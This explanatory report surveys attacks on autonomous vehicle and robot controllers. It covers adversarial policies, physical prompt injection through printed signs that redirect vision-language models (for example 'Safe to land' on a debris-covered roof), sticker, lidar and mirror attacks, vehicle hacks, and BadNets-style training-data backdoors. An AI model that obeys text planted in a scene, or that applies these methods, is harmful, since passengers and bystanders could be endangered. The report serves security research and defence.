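Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a network disagrees with the human driver in a share ε of the situations that the human driver meets, and each step of driving has a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the network's total cost exceeds the human's by at most

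T² × ε

At 36 views a second, T = 100 is just under three seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the network would make an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes in that time if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. Doubling the length of the drive doubles this average to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 40.

The square comes from assuming that the network never recovers from a mistake. At each step it has about a 0.001 chance of making its first mistake. A mistake at step 1 spoils all 100 steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils 99, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5, half the bound.

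In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method called DAgger to limit how errors build up when a network imitates an expert. The developers let the network drive, ask an expert what the right action would have been in each situation, add the answers to the training data and train again. They tried it on steering in a kart-racing game, among other tasks. With this method, the network's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps, as long as the expert could have recovered from any single mistake within a few steps. Most mistakes on the road allow such a recovery. Without some such assumption, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training.

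The bound counts each step as right or wrong, which suits a choice between left, straight and right. It is of little use for a steering angle, because a network almost never outputs exactly the driver's angle, so ε would be close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and consistent and the machine tends to settle by itself after a disturbance.

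Their proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which pair produced them. A correction that steadies one machine destabilises the other. The network could avoid this by doing nothing, since both machines settle by themselves, but then it would not be imitating the expert. In simulations of a machine the researchers designed to be difficult, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained networks.

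This is a worst case, and it applies to networks whose output is a smooth, fixed function of the current situation, with or without added noise. Networks that commit to several actions at a time did much better in the simulations, and simple imitation is also safe if the recordings vary enough. But if a machine is inherently unstable, errors will unavoidably grow exponentially when its network is trained on recordings alone. A humanoid robot that falls over unless it constantly corrects its balance is one such machine, so its developers have good reason to train it in simulation as well.

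Errors can also build up under a written controller. If an engineer sets k₁ too high in the lane-keeping rule, the car may overshoot the lane centre and swing back harder each time. Control engineers studied such instability long before they used neural networks, and they can calculate which values of k₁ and k₂ are safe for a car whose behavior they have measured. Trained controllers add a new cause of this failure, which is gaps in the training data. Engineers can't do the same simple calculation for a network with millions of weights, and an attacker who briefly pushes the car into one of those gaps may cause a larger error than the push alone would.

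### Opponents who behave oddly

People can create unfamiliar situations for a trained controller just by how they move. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this with simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner had practised against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze the runner's network and, without access to its weights, trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with a reward only for winning.

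The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. With the position hidden, the runner won 99 percent of games against the blocker on the floor, although its losses against a normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 percent. The blocker on the floor had therefore been winning by confusing the runner, and had hardly obstructed it.

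Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was simply confused by anything it had not seen in training. They replaced the blocker with a lifeless body, and then with one that moved at random, and each won less than 1 percent of games. But in a penalty shootout, these two opponents won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games against some victims, so unfamiliarity alone explains part of the effect in that game.

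The attack was weaker in sumo, where the adversary had less freedom because a player who falls loses. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Researchers later used the same approach to beat strong Go programs, but it is less clear how well the approach would work on roads. The simulated robots received exact positions instead of camera images, and the adversary needed millions of practice steps against its victim, which is possible in a simulator but not on a street. Driving also depends on cooperation, and Gleave and colleagues point out that even an ideal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative game. For example, someone can cut in front of a perfectly good driver, knowing that the driver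 will brake.

### Text in the scene that works as a command

Some newer robots and driving systems decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes an answer. A vision-language-action model also outputs the movements. Both kinds can follow a spoken or typed instruction, such as "put the fruit in the blue basket." They can also respond to words in the scene, such as writing on a wall, because the same network processes those words and the owner's instruction.

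Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to exploit this. Their software tried many wordings, then varied colours, size and position, and kept a sign that worked across many photos of a scene. It had no access to the target model's weights, though the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's standing instructions. They tested the signs on new photos with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL 2.5. The table gives the share of photos for which the model chose the attacker's preferred answer:

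| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a particular car from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving decisions | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

The columns without a sign show how often the models failed without an attack. In the driving task, InternVL gave the answer the attacker wanted in a third of the photos even with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these errors without a sign, so nearly all of its failures were due to the signs.

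In the robotic-vehicle test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues calculated these rates from photos taken with the vehicle's camera. They also ran a closed-loop test, in which the controller's decisions determine what it sees next, with a simulated drone. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered one, after which it went to the wrong roof in 92 percent of runs.

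In the landing task, well-worded signs in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o 25.5 percent of the time. When the software also chose the colours and layout, the rate on the same photos rose to 73 percent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

Ordinary printed notes succeeded less often in a larger study. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. They ran 5,670 trials with 20 notes and one harmless message. The notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. No robot moved, and stronger models were available by then, but the gap between models suggests that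 susceptibility depends a lot on how developers train them.

The models' explanations nearly always mentioned the note when an attack succeeded, but also in many cases where the model rejected the note. A developer can therefore try to change either whether a model pays attention to text in the scene or whether it follows that text. Ignoring all text would work for a sorting robot, but a self-driving car has to follow road signs.

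The effect of a misread label can also persist after the label is out of view. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put printed labels in simulated homes where a robot had to fetch an object. A label with the object's name could make the robot attach that name to something else. Conventional code then stored the wrong name in the robot's map, where it remained, and the robot could end up delivering the wrong object.

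The attack succeeded in 67.8 percent of 59 runs. Iranmanesh and Liu started with 1,199 runs but kept only those in which the label was clearly responsible for any failure, because the robot seldom completed its task even without an attack. They also replaced the robot's original object detector, which was not susceptible to printed words, so the result applies to a type of design that other robots use and not to this robot as its makers built it.

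Attackers may try to slow a robot down as well as redirect it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text that makes a model reason for longer before it acts, which could make a controller miss its deadlines. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a single physical patch disrupts several robot-control networks, and the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by where they place the patch.

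Text in a scene is a new danger for controllers, but the underlying mistake, treating data as commands, is decades old in conventional software. If a program inserts whatever a user types directly into a database command, the user can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that nothing in the data can become a command. Developers can train a vision-language model to favour its owner's instructions, but they have no equivalent way to enforce the separation.

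### Written planners that obey their rules

Written controllers have their own characteristic failures, including memory errors and race conditions. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two programs acts first. For example, one program may update the car's distance e from the lane centre and then its angle θ. If the steering program reads both values between the two updates, it combines a new distance with an old angle. This may happen only once in thousands of hours, so it is hard to reproduce.

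Wrong units are another well-known cause of failure. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another expected newton-seconds.

These errors can come from the software around a network, though not from the network's arithmetic alone. If a network was trained on car speeds in kilometres per hour but the surrounding code supplies them in miles per hour, the network will act on the wrong speed, just as a written controller would.

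Engineers can trace failures like these to a faulty line or interface, but written controllers can also fail without such a fault. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that places simulated objects, cars and pedestrians where they should not affect a self-driving car, then checks whether the planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre anyway. The tool found nine vulnerabilities in the rule-based planners of Apollo and Autoware. One was probably an ordinary bug, and the other eight came from cautious design choices that worked as the engineers intended.

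One of them involves simple arithmetic. Apollo 5.0 keeps 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object. If there are objects just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

of free space. Its default width for the car is 2.11 metres, so it treats the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road the car stops permanently, even though the lane is empty.

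Autoware keeps a clearance of 1.2 metres and has the same problem on wider roads. In simulation, a car running Autoware was still stopped after about 30 minutes. Wan and colleagues also manually drove a real car past two roadside objects and ran the recorded sensor data through Autoware's planner, which planned a stop in every frame.

Two of Apollo's other vulnerabilities involve misjudged intentions. At a four-way stop, Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first. It treats parked bicycles near the road as such vehicles, so it waits for them indefinitely. It may also fail to change lanes because it treats a car behind it as occupying the next lane, even when that car is still within its own lane.

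Wan and colleagues looked only for excessive caution, so their attacks make cars stop or miss turns rather than crash into things, although a sudden stop on a motorway exit can also be dangerous. They gave the planners perfect information about nearby objects, so the vulnerabilities do not come from learned perception.

A network trained on human driving might well avoid some of these failures, since people routinely drive between boxes on either side of a road. This supports the view that replacing written code with a trained network removes flaws. But Apollo's engineers can calculate exactly when their code will fail this way. With objects at both edges, it treats any lane narrower than 2.91 metres as blocked, because it adds 0.4 metres of clearance on each side to the car's width of 2.11 metres. The engineers can reduce that clearance, though the car would then pass closer to real obstacles.

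### Which failures are new

Wan and colleagues' results show that hand-written planners can also work as their designers intended and still be manipulated from the roadside, so this failure isn't unique to trained controllers. Written controllers can share weaknesses too. Apollo and Autoware have quite different code, but both have the buffer problem because both teams made the same cautious choice. Separately trained networks that misread the same altered photo are a more extreme case of shared weakness.

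Adversarial examples are the best candidate for a new kind of failure. The harmful change can be invisible to people and spread over thousands of inputs, and an attacker with the weights can calculate it in seconds using the developers' own training method. Wan and colleagues' tool also finds vulnerabilities quickly, in 46 seconds on average, but engineers can trace each one to a condition in the code and use that condition to work out which other situations it affects. A successful attack on a network yields one bad input and very little information about where the others are.

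Adversarial policies resemble a failure that written controllers also have. A car that follows closely enough to stop Apollo changing lanes exploits the way the planner interprets another vehicle's position, much as the blocker on the floor exploits the runner. Apollo's failure comes from a threshold of 2.5 metres that anyone can look up in the source code. Gleave and colleagues showed that the blocker produces unusual activity inside the runner's network, but they could not identify a number that an engineer could change.

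## Which attacks have taken control of real vehicles

The attacks in the previous section were mostly tested in simulators or on stored photos. Fooling a real vehicle is harder, because an altered sign has to work from many distances and in changing light, and the car may combine camera images with other information. An attacker who breaks into the car's software avoids this problem, because a computer inside the car can send commands directly to the brakes or steering. Researchers have done this with cars on sale to the public. The closest camera-based equivalent is a 2019 test in which stickers on the road led a Tesla into the wrong lane.

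### Remote control of a Jeep

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely broke into the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee and interfered with the car's driving functions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software update, as Öz reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (2026).

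The entertainment system was connected to the car's other computers, so the researchers could reach those computers through it. They didn't have to fool a sensor or understand how the car made decisions. Their false commands bypassed the Jeep's human driver to reach the car's machinery, and would have bypassed a learned controller in the same way.

One flaw exposed a whole product line to attack, while a sign altered with stickers affects only the cars that drive past it. But a single update fixed the flaw.

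In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, reported that it could take remote control of a Tesla's steering, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. The team used the stickers in a separate experiment.

### Flaws in apps and cloud services

Most software flaws connected with cars are much less dramatic. In a 2026 paper in *Software Quality Journal*, Srijita Basu and colleagues sorted 413 automotive vulnerabilities added to the US National Vulnerability Database between January 2022 and September 2024. The largest group, 36.2 percent, was in external applications, meaning phone apps, websites and cloud services that exchange data with the car. Another 23.5 percent were in chips and embedded software, and 14.8 percent were in telematics, the software that records and transmits data about how the car is running.

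The systems with the most flaws are not necessarily the ones that most endanger people in the car. The university headed its announcement *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, which may be true of the number of flaws, although almost two thirds of them were outside the largest category. But a flaw in an app may reveal only where the owner has been. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes a case from 2022 in which researchers reached the internal systems of several carmakers through poorly secured interfaces and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles. Access to such data is a serious breach of privacy, but it does not give an attacker control of the steering.

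Basu told Öz that the findings don't mean every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the study can't establish what share of cars someone could hack. How far an intruder gets depends on the barriers between the first computer they break into and the safety-critical ones.

The shift towards external software appears real. Basu and colleagues compared their data with research on 2010 to 2019 and found that the share of external software had risen even when they applied the older study's method to the new records. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) found the same movement from embedded systems to external applications between 2018 and 2024. But the periods overlap, so the second result is not fully independent of the first. That paper also warns that the public descriptions of some flaws say very little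 about how an attacker would get in, so some flaws could be misclassified in any such study.

Basu and colleagues ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Some of these may not give an attacker a way into a car, because a project that includes a vulnerable library may never call the faulty function. But the same library often appears in several projects, so one flaw can affect all of them.

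### Forged messages inside the car

An intruder who controls one of a car's computers must still get past the network that connects it to the others. Many cars have used the controller area network, or CAN, for decades. Its newest version, CAN XL, carries longer messages at higher speed, and engineers expect it to become the main network for driver assistance.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and two other institutions found seven previously unknown flaws in the CAN XL rules, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026). CAN XL's rules for sending messages and handling errors had also kept every known weakness of the older versions. An attacker in control of one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, shut down other computers, or send different information to different systems. In the running example, the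 controller might send an order to turn the wheels two degrees to the left, and the steering unit might receive an order to turn them five degrees to the right. The attack would work the same way whether a neural network or a written rule had calculated the two degrees.

The researchers confirmed the flaws on commercial CAN XL hardware, using a test setup that imitates a vehicle's network. They did not attack a complete car, and the flaws do not give an attacker access from outside. The flaws are in the standard itself, so every device that follows it has them. Few production vehicles use CAN XL so far, so there is still time to change the standard. One manufacturer has already released a fix for bugs in its own product.

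The Pwn2Own Automotive hacking contest pays researchers for demonstrating flaws that manufacturers don't know about. VicOne's *Shifting Gears 2025 Automotive Cybersecurity Report* (2025) says that contestants at the first edition, in January 2024, found several in each of four categories: Tesla, electric car chargers, entertainment systems and automotive operating systems. VicOne sells car security and co-hosted the contest, so it has an interest in results that look alarming, though a contestant has to make an attack work to win. The categories are all conventional software, and a contestant can win by breaking into a charger without gaining access to a car's brakes. The contest is therefore good evidence that unknown flaws are common in these products, but weak evidence about how many of them give access to the steering.

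### Stickers against four commercial cars

The most informative test of manipulated inputs on real products is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published traffic-sign sticker attacks on four borrowed or rented cars. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four, but they named five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

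All the attacks were hiding attacks, in which stickers on a genuine sign are meant to stop the car from detecting it. Wang and colleagues chose the three published methods that had already worked in physical tests on networks they weren't designed for. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with those teams' advice. On the original networks, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published versions and the third did considerably better.

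The cars' own networks were secret. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the stickers on two public networks and relied on the tendency of different networks to make the same mistakes. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, with one car able to do both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, and with three attacks and two public networks there were

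5 × 3 × 2 = 30

combinations to test. On sunny afternoons, on the empty roof of a parking structure, the researchers drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They did this three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
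|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. None of the attacks hid the speed limit sign from that car. The FTE attack, which had the best published record and had once fooled a commercial car of unknown make, failed in every combination.

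The 51.6 and 6.67 percent figures are not fully comparable because the original papers mostly counted single camera frames in which a network missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. Wang and colleagues also estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they included every car sold by all five candidate brands but tested only one model from each of four.

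The low speed on the roof probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a street, because the stickers had to keep working about six times as long. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

The four-car test measured only what appeared on the dashboard. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, announced the study with a warning that such attacks can cause cars to ignore road commands, brake suddenly or speed, but the test did not establish any of these effects. Even in the two successful combinations, the display alone does not show whether a car would have driven through the stop sign.

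### How cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested kept treating a sign as present after it was removed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute before driving past the place where it had stood. In every trial, those three cars cleared the sign only after passing that spot. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

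This is sensible engineering, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it. It also makes the attacker's task very unequal. Suppose a car takes 50 frames as it approaches and remembers any sign that it detects in a single one of them. Someone who wants to hide a real sign has to fool the car in all 50 frames. If the attack works on 90 percent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of hiding the sign is

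0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

Someone who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one frame. If that attack works on just 10 percent of frames, its chance of failing every time is again 0.9⁵⁰, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 percent.

Frames are not independent, though, because consecutive ones show the same stickers from nearly the same angle. An attack that fools one frame will probably fool the next. If all 50 frames always agreed, hiding would work 90 percent of the time and the false sign would work only 10 percent of the time, making hiding the more reliable attack.

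Wang and colleagues used stretches of road instead of frames. A stretch is the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If a sign is visible for d metres, the car's speed is v and memorising takes t seconds, there are m = d/(v × t) stretches. With the same chance x of success in each,

hiding works with probability x^m, and a false sign with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With five stretches and x = 0.5, the probability is 3 percent for hiding and 97 percent for a false sign. The calculation still assumes that the stretches are independent, which is more plausible for views several metres apart than for neighbouring frames.

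They then printed the attacks, measured them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres and put the results into a version of this formula that lets x vary with distance. Against a network whose weights the attacker knew, RP₂ worked on 57 percent of frames on average. It worked on only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, which would give the car a good chance to see the sign, so its calculated success over the whole approach was 6.6 percent. SIB's success fell from 87 percent per frame to a calculated 45 percent per approach. Against networks the attacker did not know, the three attacks averaged 39 percent per frame and under 13 percent per approach, much closer to what happened on the parking roof.

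Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Some of the cars may have better sign detectors, or detectors that differ too much from the public networks for the stickers to work on them. Four cars are too few to separate these causes.

The success rates for false signs, 88 percent with known weights and 64 percent without, were also calculated. Wang and colleagues did not show false signs to the commercial cars. A real attacker might not use an adversarial example for this, since an ordinary stop sign on a pole would work and would also fool human drivers.

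They also left out attacks that turn one sign into another, such as a 50 into an 80. The outcome of such an attack would depend on what the car does when a later reading disagrees with an earlier one. If the car keeps the first reading, the stickers have to work from far away, but if it uses the newest, they only have to work in the last few metres before the sign.

### Lane markings

In 2019, Keen Security Lab used stickers to make small changes to the road surface that misled a Tesla on Autopilot into entering the oncoming lane. By the definition used here, this was hijacking by manipulated inputs, because the people who placed the stickers determined where the car went. Experts who spoke to FreightWaves said the trick raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles, which may be right if an attack has to involve breaking into something.

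The demonstration also involved only one car on a closed course, and an attentive driver could have steered back. Sato and colleagues later designed road-surface patches that made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within the time a driver needs to react, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026). This is more worrying than a slow drift because the safety of such a system depends on an attentive driver.

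The same paper cites a study in which attacks that hid an object from a network more than 70 percent of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system. Tracking software may keep track of an object through a few missed frames, and a planner may brake for other reasons. It is plausible that both results hold, because steering depends on lane lines continuously, while a car usually has several chances to detect an object or a sign.

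### Lidar and cameras

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, so an attacker can use a second laser to fake returns from objects that don't exist. *SoK* (2025) traces such attacks step by step through driving systems. A false object leads to braking only if, among other conditions, the attacker keeps up the attack for long enough and the car prioritizes lidar over its other sensors.

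Many self-driving cars also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan against a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this step on real ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, with three popular methods. An error that large could put a car in the wrong lane or off the road, but *SLAMSpoof* measured only the position error.

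Attacks that feed false returns to a car's lidar had often failed on city streets and indoors, where a scan contains many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them much more effective there by changing the pattern of false returns over time. The paper also proposed a defence that checks the lidar position against the car's inertial sensors, which measure its motion and can't be reached by a laser. The defence detected the attacks and reduced the drift in the car's estimated position.

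Flat mirrors can fool lidar without the electronics and careful aim that lasers need. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed in controlled physical experiments that mirrors redirecting the lidar beam could make obstacles appear or conceal real ones. It also showed that this effect led the driving software Autoware into hazardous behavior.

Stereo cameras have a related weakness. They judge distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far it shifts between them. On a regular pattern such as a striped fence, many points look alike and the system may match the wrong ones. When researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system behind it placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test facility, according to the University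 of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that such patterns also occur naturally, so the flaw is a safety problem even without an attacker.

Traditional depth algorithms and trained networks both had this weakness. *SLAMSpoof* attacked scan matching, which compares shapes geometrically, and a hand-written controller that relied on the resulting position would go as far wrong as a learned one. Much of the evidence about sensor attacks is therefore about sensors rather than learning, and these flaws exist whether the planner is hand-written or learned.

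Other recent attacks are further from controlling a car. Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure into one picture, and *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes a pulsed light that makes the two exposures inconsistent. On a Wyze camera, the light triggered the built-in response to poor visibility in all 10 trials, while steady light and random flashing never did. Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) mentions a method from researchers in Munich that requires someone to stick special tape over a lidar or camera. An attacker with that access could also cover the sensors with ordinary tape, though a car would be more likely to detect it.

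### Tests of end-to-end systems

The sign study provides little evidence about end-to-end systems, because the cars in it had a separate function that detected signs, stored them and displayed them to the driver. An end-to-end network may have no such memory. It might ignore a brief misreading of a sign, or it might respond at once.

The most useful evidence so far comes from a simulator. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests on three unmodified open-source driving programs from a public competition. Their attacker knows the weights of the network that processes the camera images but nothing else about the program, and can place one printed patch in the scene.

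A patch designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, but its design had to account for the lighting in the simulator. Against one program, TCP, neither a patch calculated without the lighting correction nor random noise had any effect.

Steering was much harder to attack. Wong and colleagues designed some patches to send a car on a straight road left into the opposing lane, and others to make it go straight on instead of turning right. The patches changed the path that the network proposed, but in TCP and a second program, NEAT, the car stayed in its lane because conventional code processed the network's output before it reached the wheels.

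Part of that code is a PID controller, a standard formula that sets the steering from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The other part is a rule that compares the network's path with the next GPS point on the route. If they differ too much, the program steers towards the GPS point. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the attack succeeded and the car left its lane. NEAT kept to its lane even without the rule, probably because of its PID controller. The rule alone makes a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of the locations in the simulated town.

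This is good evidence for keeping some written code around a network, but the rule did nothing against attacks that made the car stop. A real car's GPS position can also be off by several metres, so a carmaker couldn't let it overrule the network as freely. And the attacker in this study did not try to design a patch to get around the rule. The third program, Rails, is the closest of the three to pure end-to-end driving, because it sends the network's steering command more directly to the car and has no GPS input, but Wong and colleagues give no steering result for it.

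Newer planners propose several paths and score them. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes an attack on the scoring, tested with patches inserted into recorded drives. One planner, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision in 4.9 percent of cases without the patch and 22.8 percent with it. In a closer analysis of one recording, the collision rate doubled for two planners, from 16.7 to 33.3 percent, but none of them left the road or drove the wrong way. The patches mainly made the planners run into things ahead. Because the scenes were recordings, a bad decision could not change the camera images that followed, so the test can't show whether a car would have recovered in time.

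*AD²* (2026) again tested attacks in closed-loop simulation, but with other traffic on the road, driving programs that use more than a camera, and an attacker who doesn't know the network's internals. It also varied how often the attack occurred, which matters because a car can recover from a single bad frame. Of the earlier attacks on complete end-to-end systems that the paper compares, one was simulated without traffic and another was tested only on recorded data.

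Outside simulators, the targets have been small or experimental vehicles. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that Burbano and colleagues' printed text signs misled a small robotic car in both good and bad lighting. Full-size tests take much more effort. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on networks that map the road as the car drives. The team ran its own test vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park, with special permission. One person operated the car, another watched for pedestrians while holding a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the attack equipment (a flashlight in one experiment).

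None of these studies attacked a commercial end-to-end system, such as Tesla's version 12 or its successors, on a road. The simulator results make it likely that some inputs would stop such a system or disturb its path. It is unknown how easily an attacker without the weights could find those inputs, or whether the remaining hand-written code would limit their effect.

### Attacks outside research

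Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, and they generally choose their conditions and tell the manufacturer what they found. People with other motives have also interfered with self-driving cars, using much simpler methods.

In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver stopped dozens of Waymo's cars by pulling in front of them and surrounding them with traffic cones, which the cars treat as a road closure. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man also threw eggs at Waymo cars seven times in October alone, and that the incidents cost the company about $2,000. The district attorney's office did not press charges because it found no damage and therefore believed there was no crime.

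The man controlled what the cars did by changing what their sensors detected. He needed no model weights, gradients or access to Waymo's software. The case closely fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that attackers choose the easiest method. For someone who only wants to stop a particular car, putting an object on the road is easier than using a software exploit or an adversarial patch. Cones would not help someone stop a thousand cars in different cities, and an attack on conventional software looks much more practical for that.

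There is no well-documented public case of a criminal or a state remotely taking over the steering or brakes of a moving car. Criminals do attack car electronics, for example by relaying the signal of a wireless key to open and start a car, but they want to own the car and have no reason to steer it from a distance. In wartime, states send false satellite-navigation signals to drones, but these deceive a receiver, not a trained network.

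According to Öz, only 17 automotive-relevant vulnerabilities from the period that Basu and colleagues studied were in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw can be listed there without anyone having used it against a car's driving functions. VicOne counted over a hundred automotive cybersecurity incidents in the first half of 2024, but some were linked to flaws from its own contest, so the count doesn't measure attacks on moving vehicles either.

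The more likely investigators are to recognise an attack, the more strongly a lack of reports suggests that few attacks have happened. Suppose investigators recognise half of all software takeovers, because intruders tend to leave traces in logs or files. If there had been five takeovers, the chance that none was recognised would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had been fewer than five.

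If they recognise only one in twenty attacks with altered signs or road markings, the chance of no recognised case would still be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5 percent, after 58 such attacks, and 60 percent after ten. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but a low rate is reasonable because the attacker can peel off the stickers afterwards and the car's records will show what looks like an ordinary driving error. The absence of recognised cases is therefore much weaker evidence against manipulated inputs than against break-ins.

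Official records would miss some cases even when everybody knew what had happened. The Denver cones were reported in newspapers, but without a charge they won't appear in prosecution statistics. A lack of reports is also weak evidence about the future, because cars that drive without an attentive human are still few and attackers have had little to gain from them. It is much better evidence that no large attack has happened, because owners, police and insurers would all have noticed if someone had made hundreds of cars brake at the same moment.

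## Whether tampering with data, weights and updates can be detected

Someone who tampers with a controller changes data or files that the owner may still have, whereas stickers on a sign can be gone before anyone investigates. The owner can look through the training data, test the finished network and check the files in each car. How much these checks reveal depends mostly on when the attacker made the change.

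### Poisoned training data

Much of the research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to an experiment with traffic signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to sort US signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop sign photos, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and labelled the copies as speed limits.

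The finished network classified 90 percent of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs. On ordinary photos its average accuracy was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network without the backdoor. A company that had outsourced the training and tested the network on its own photos would have had no reason to reject it. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

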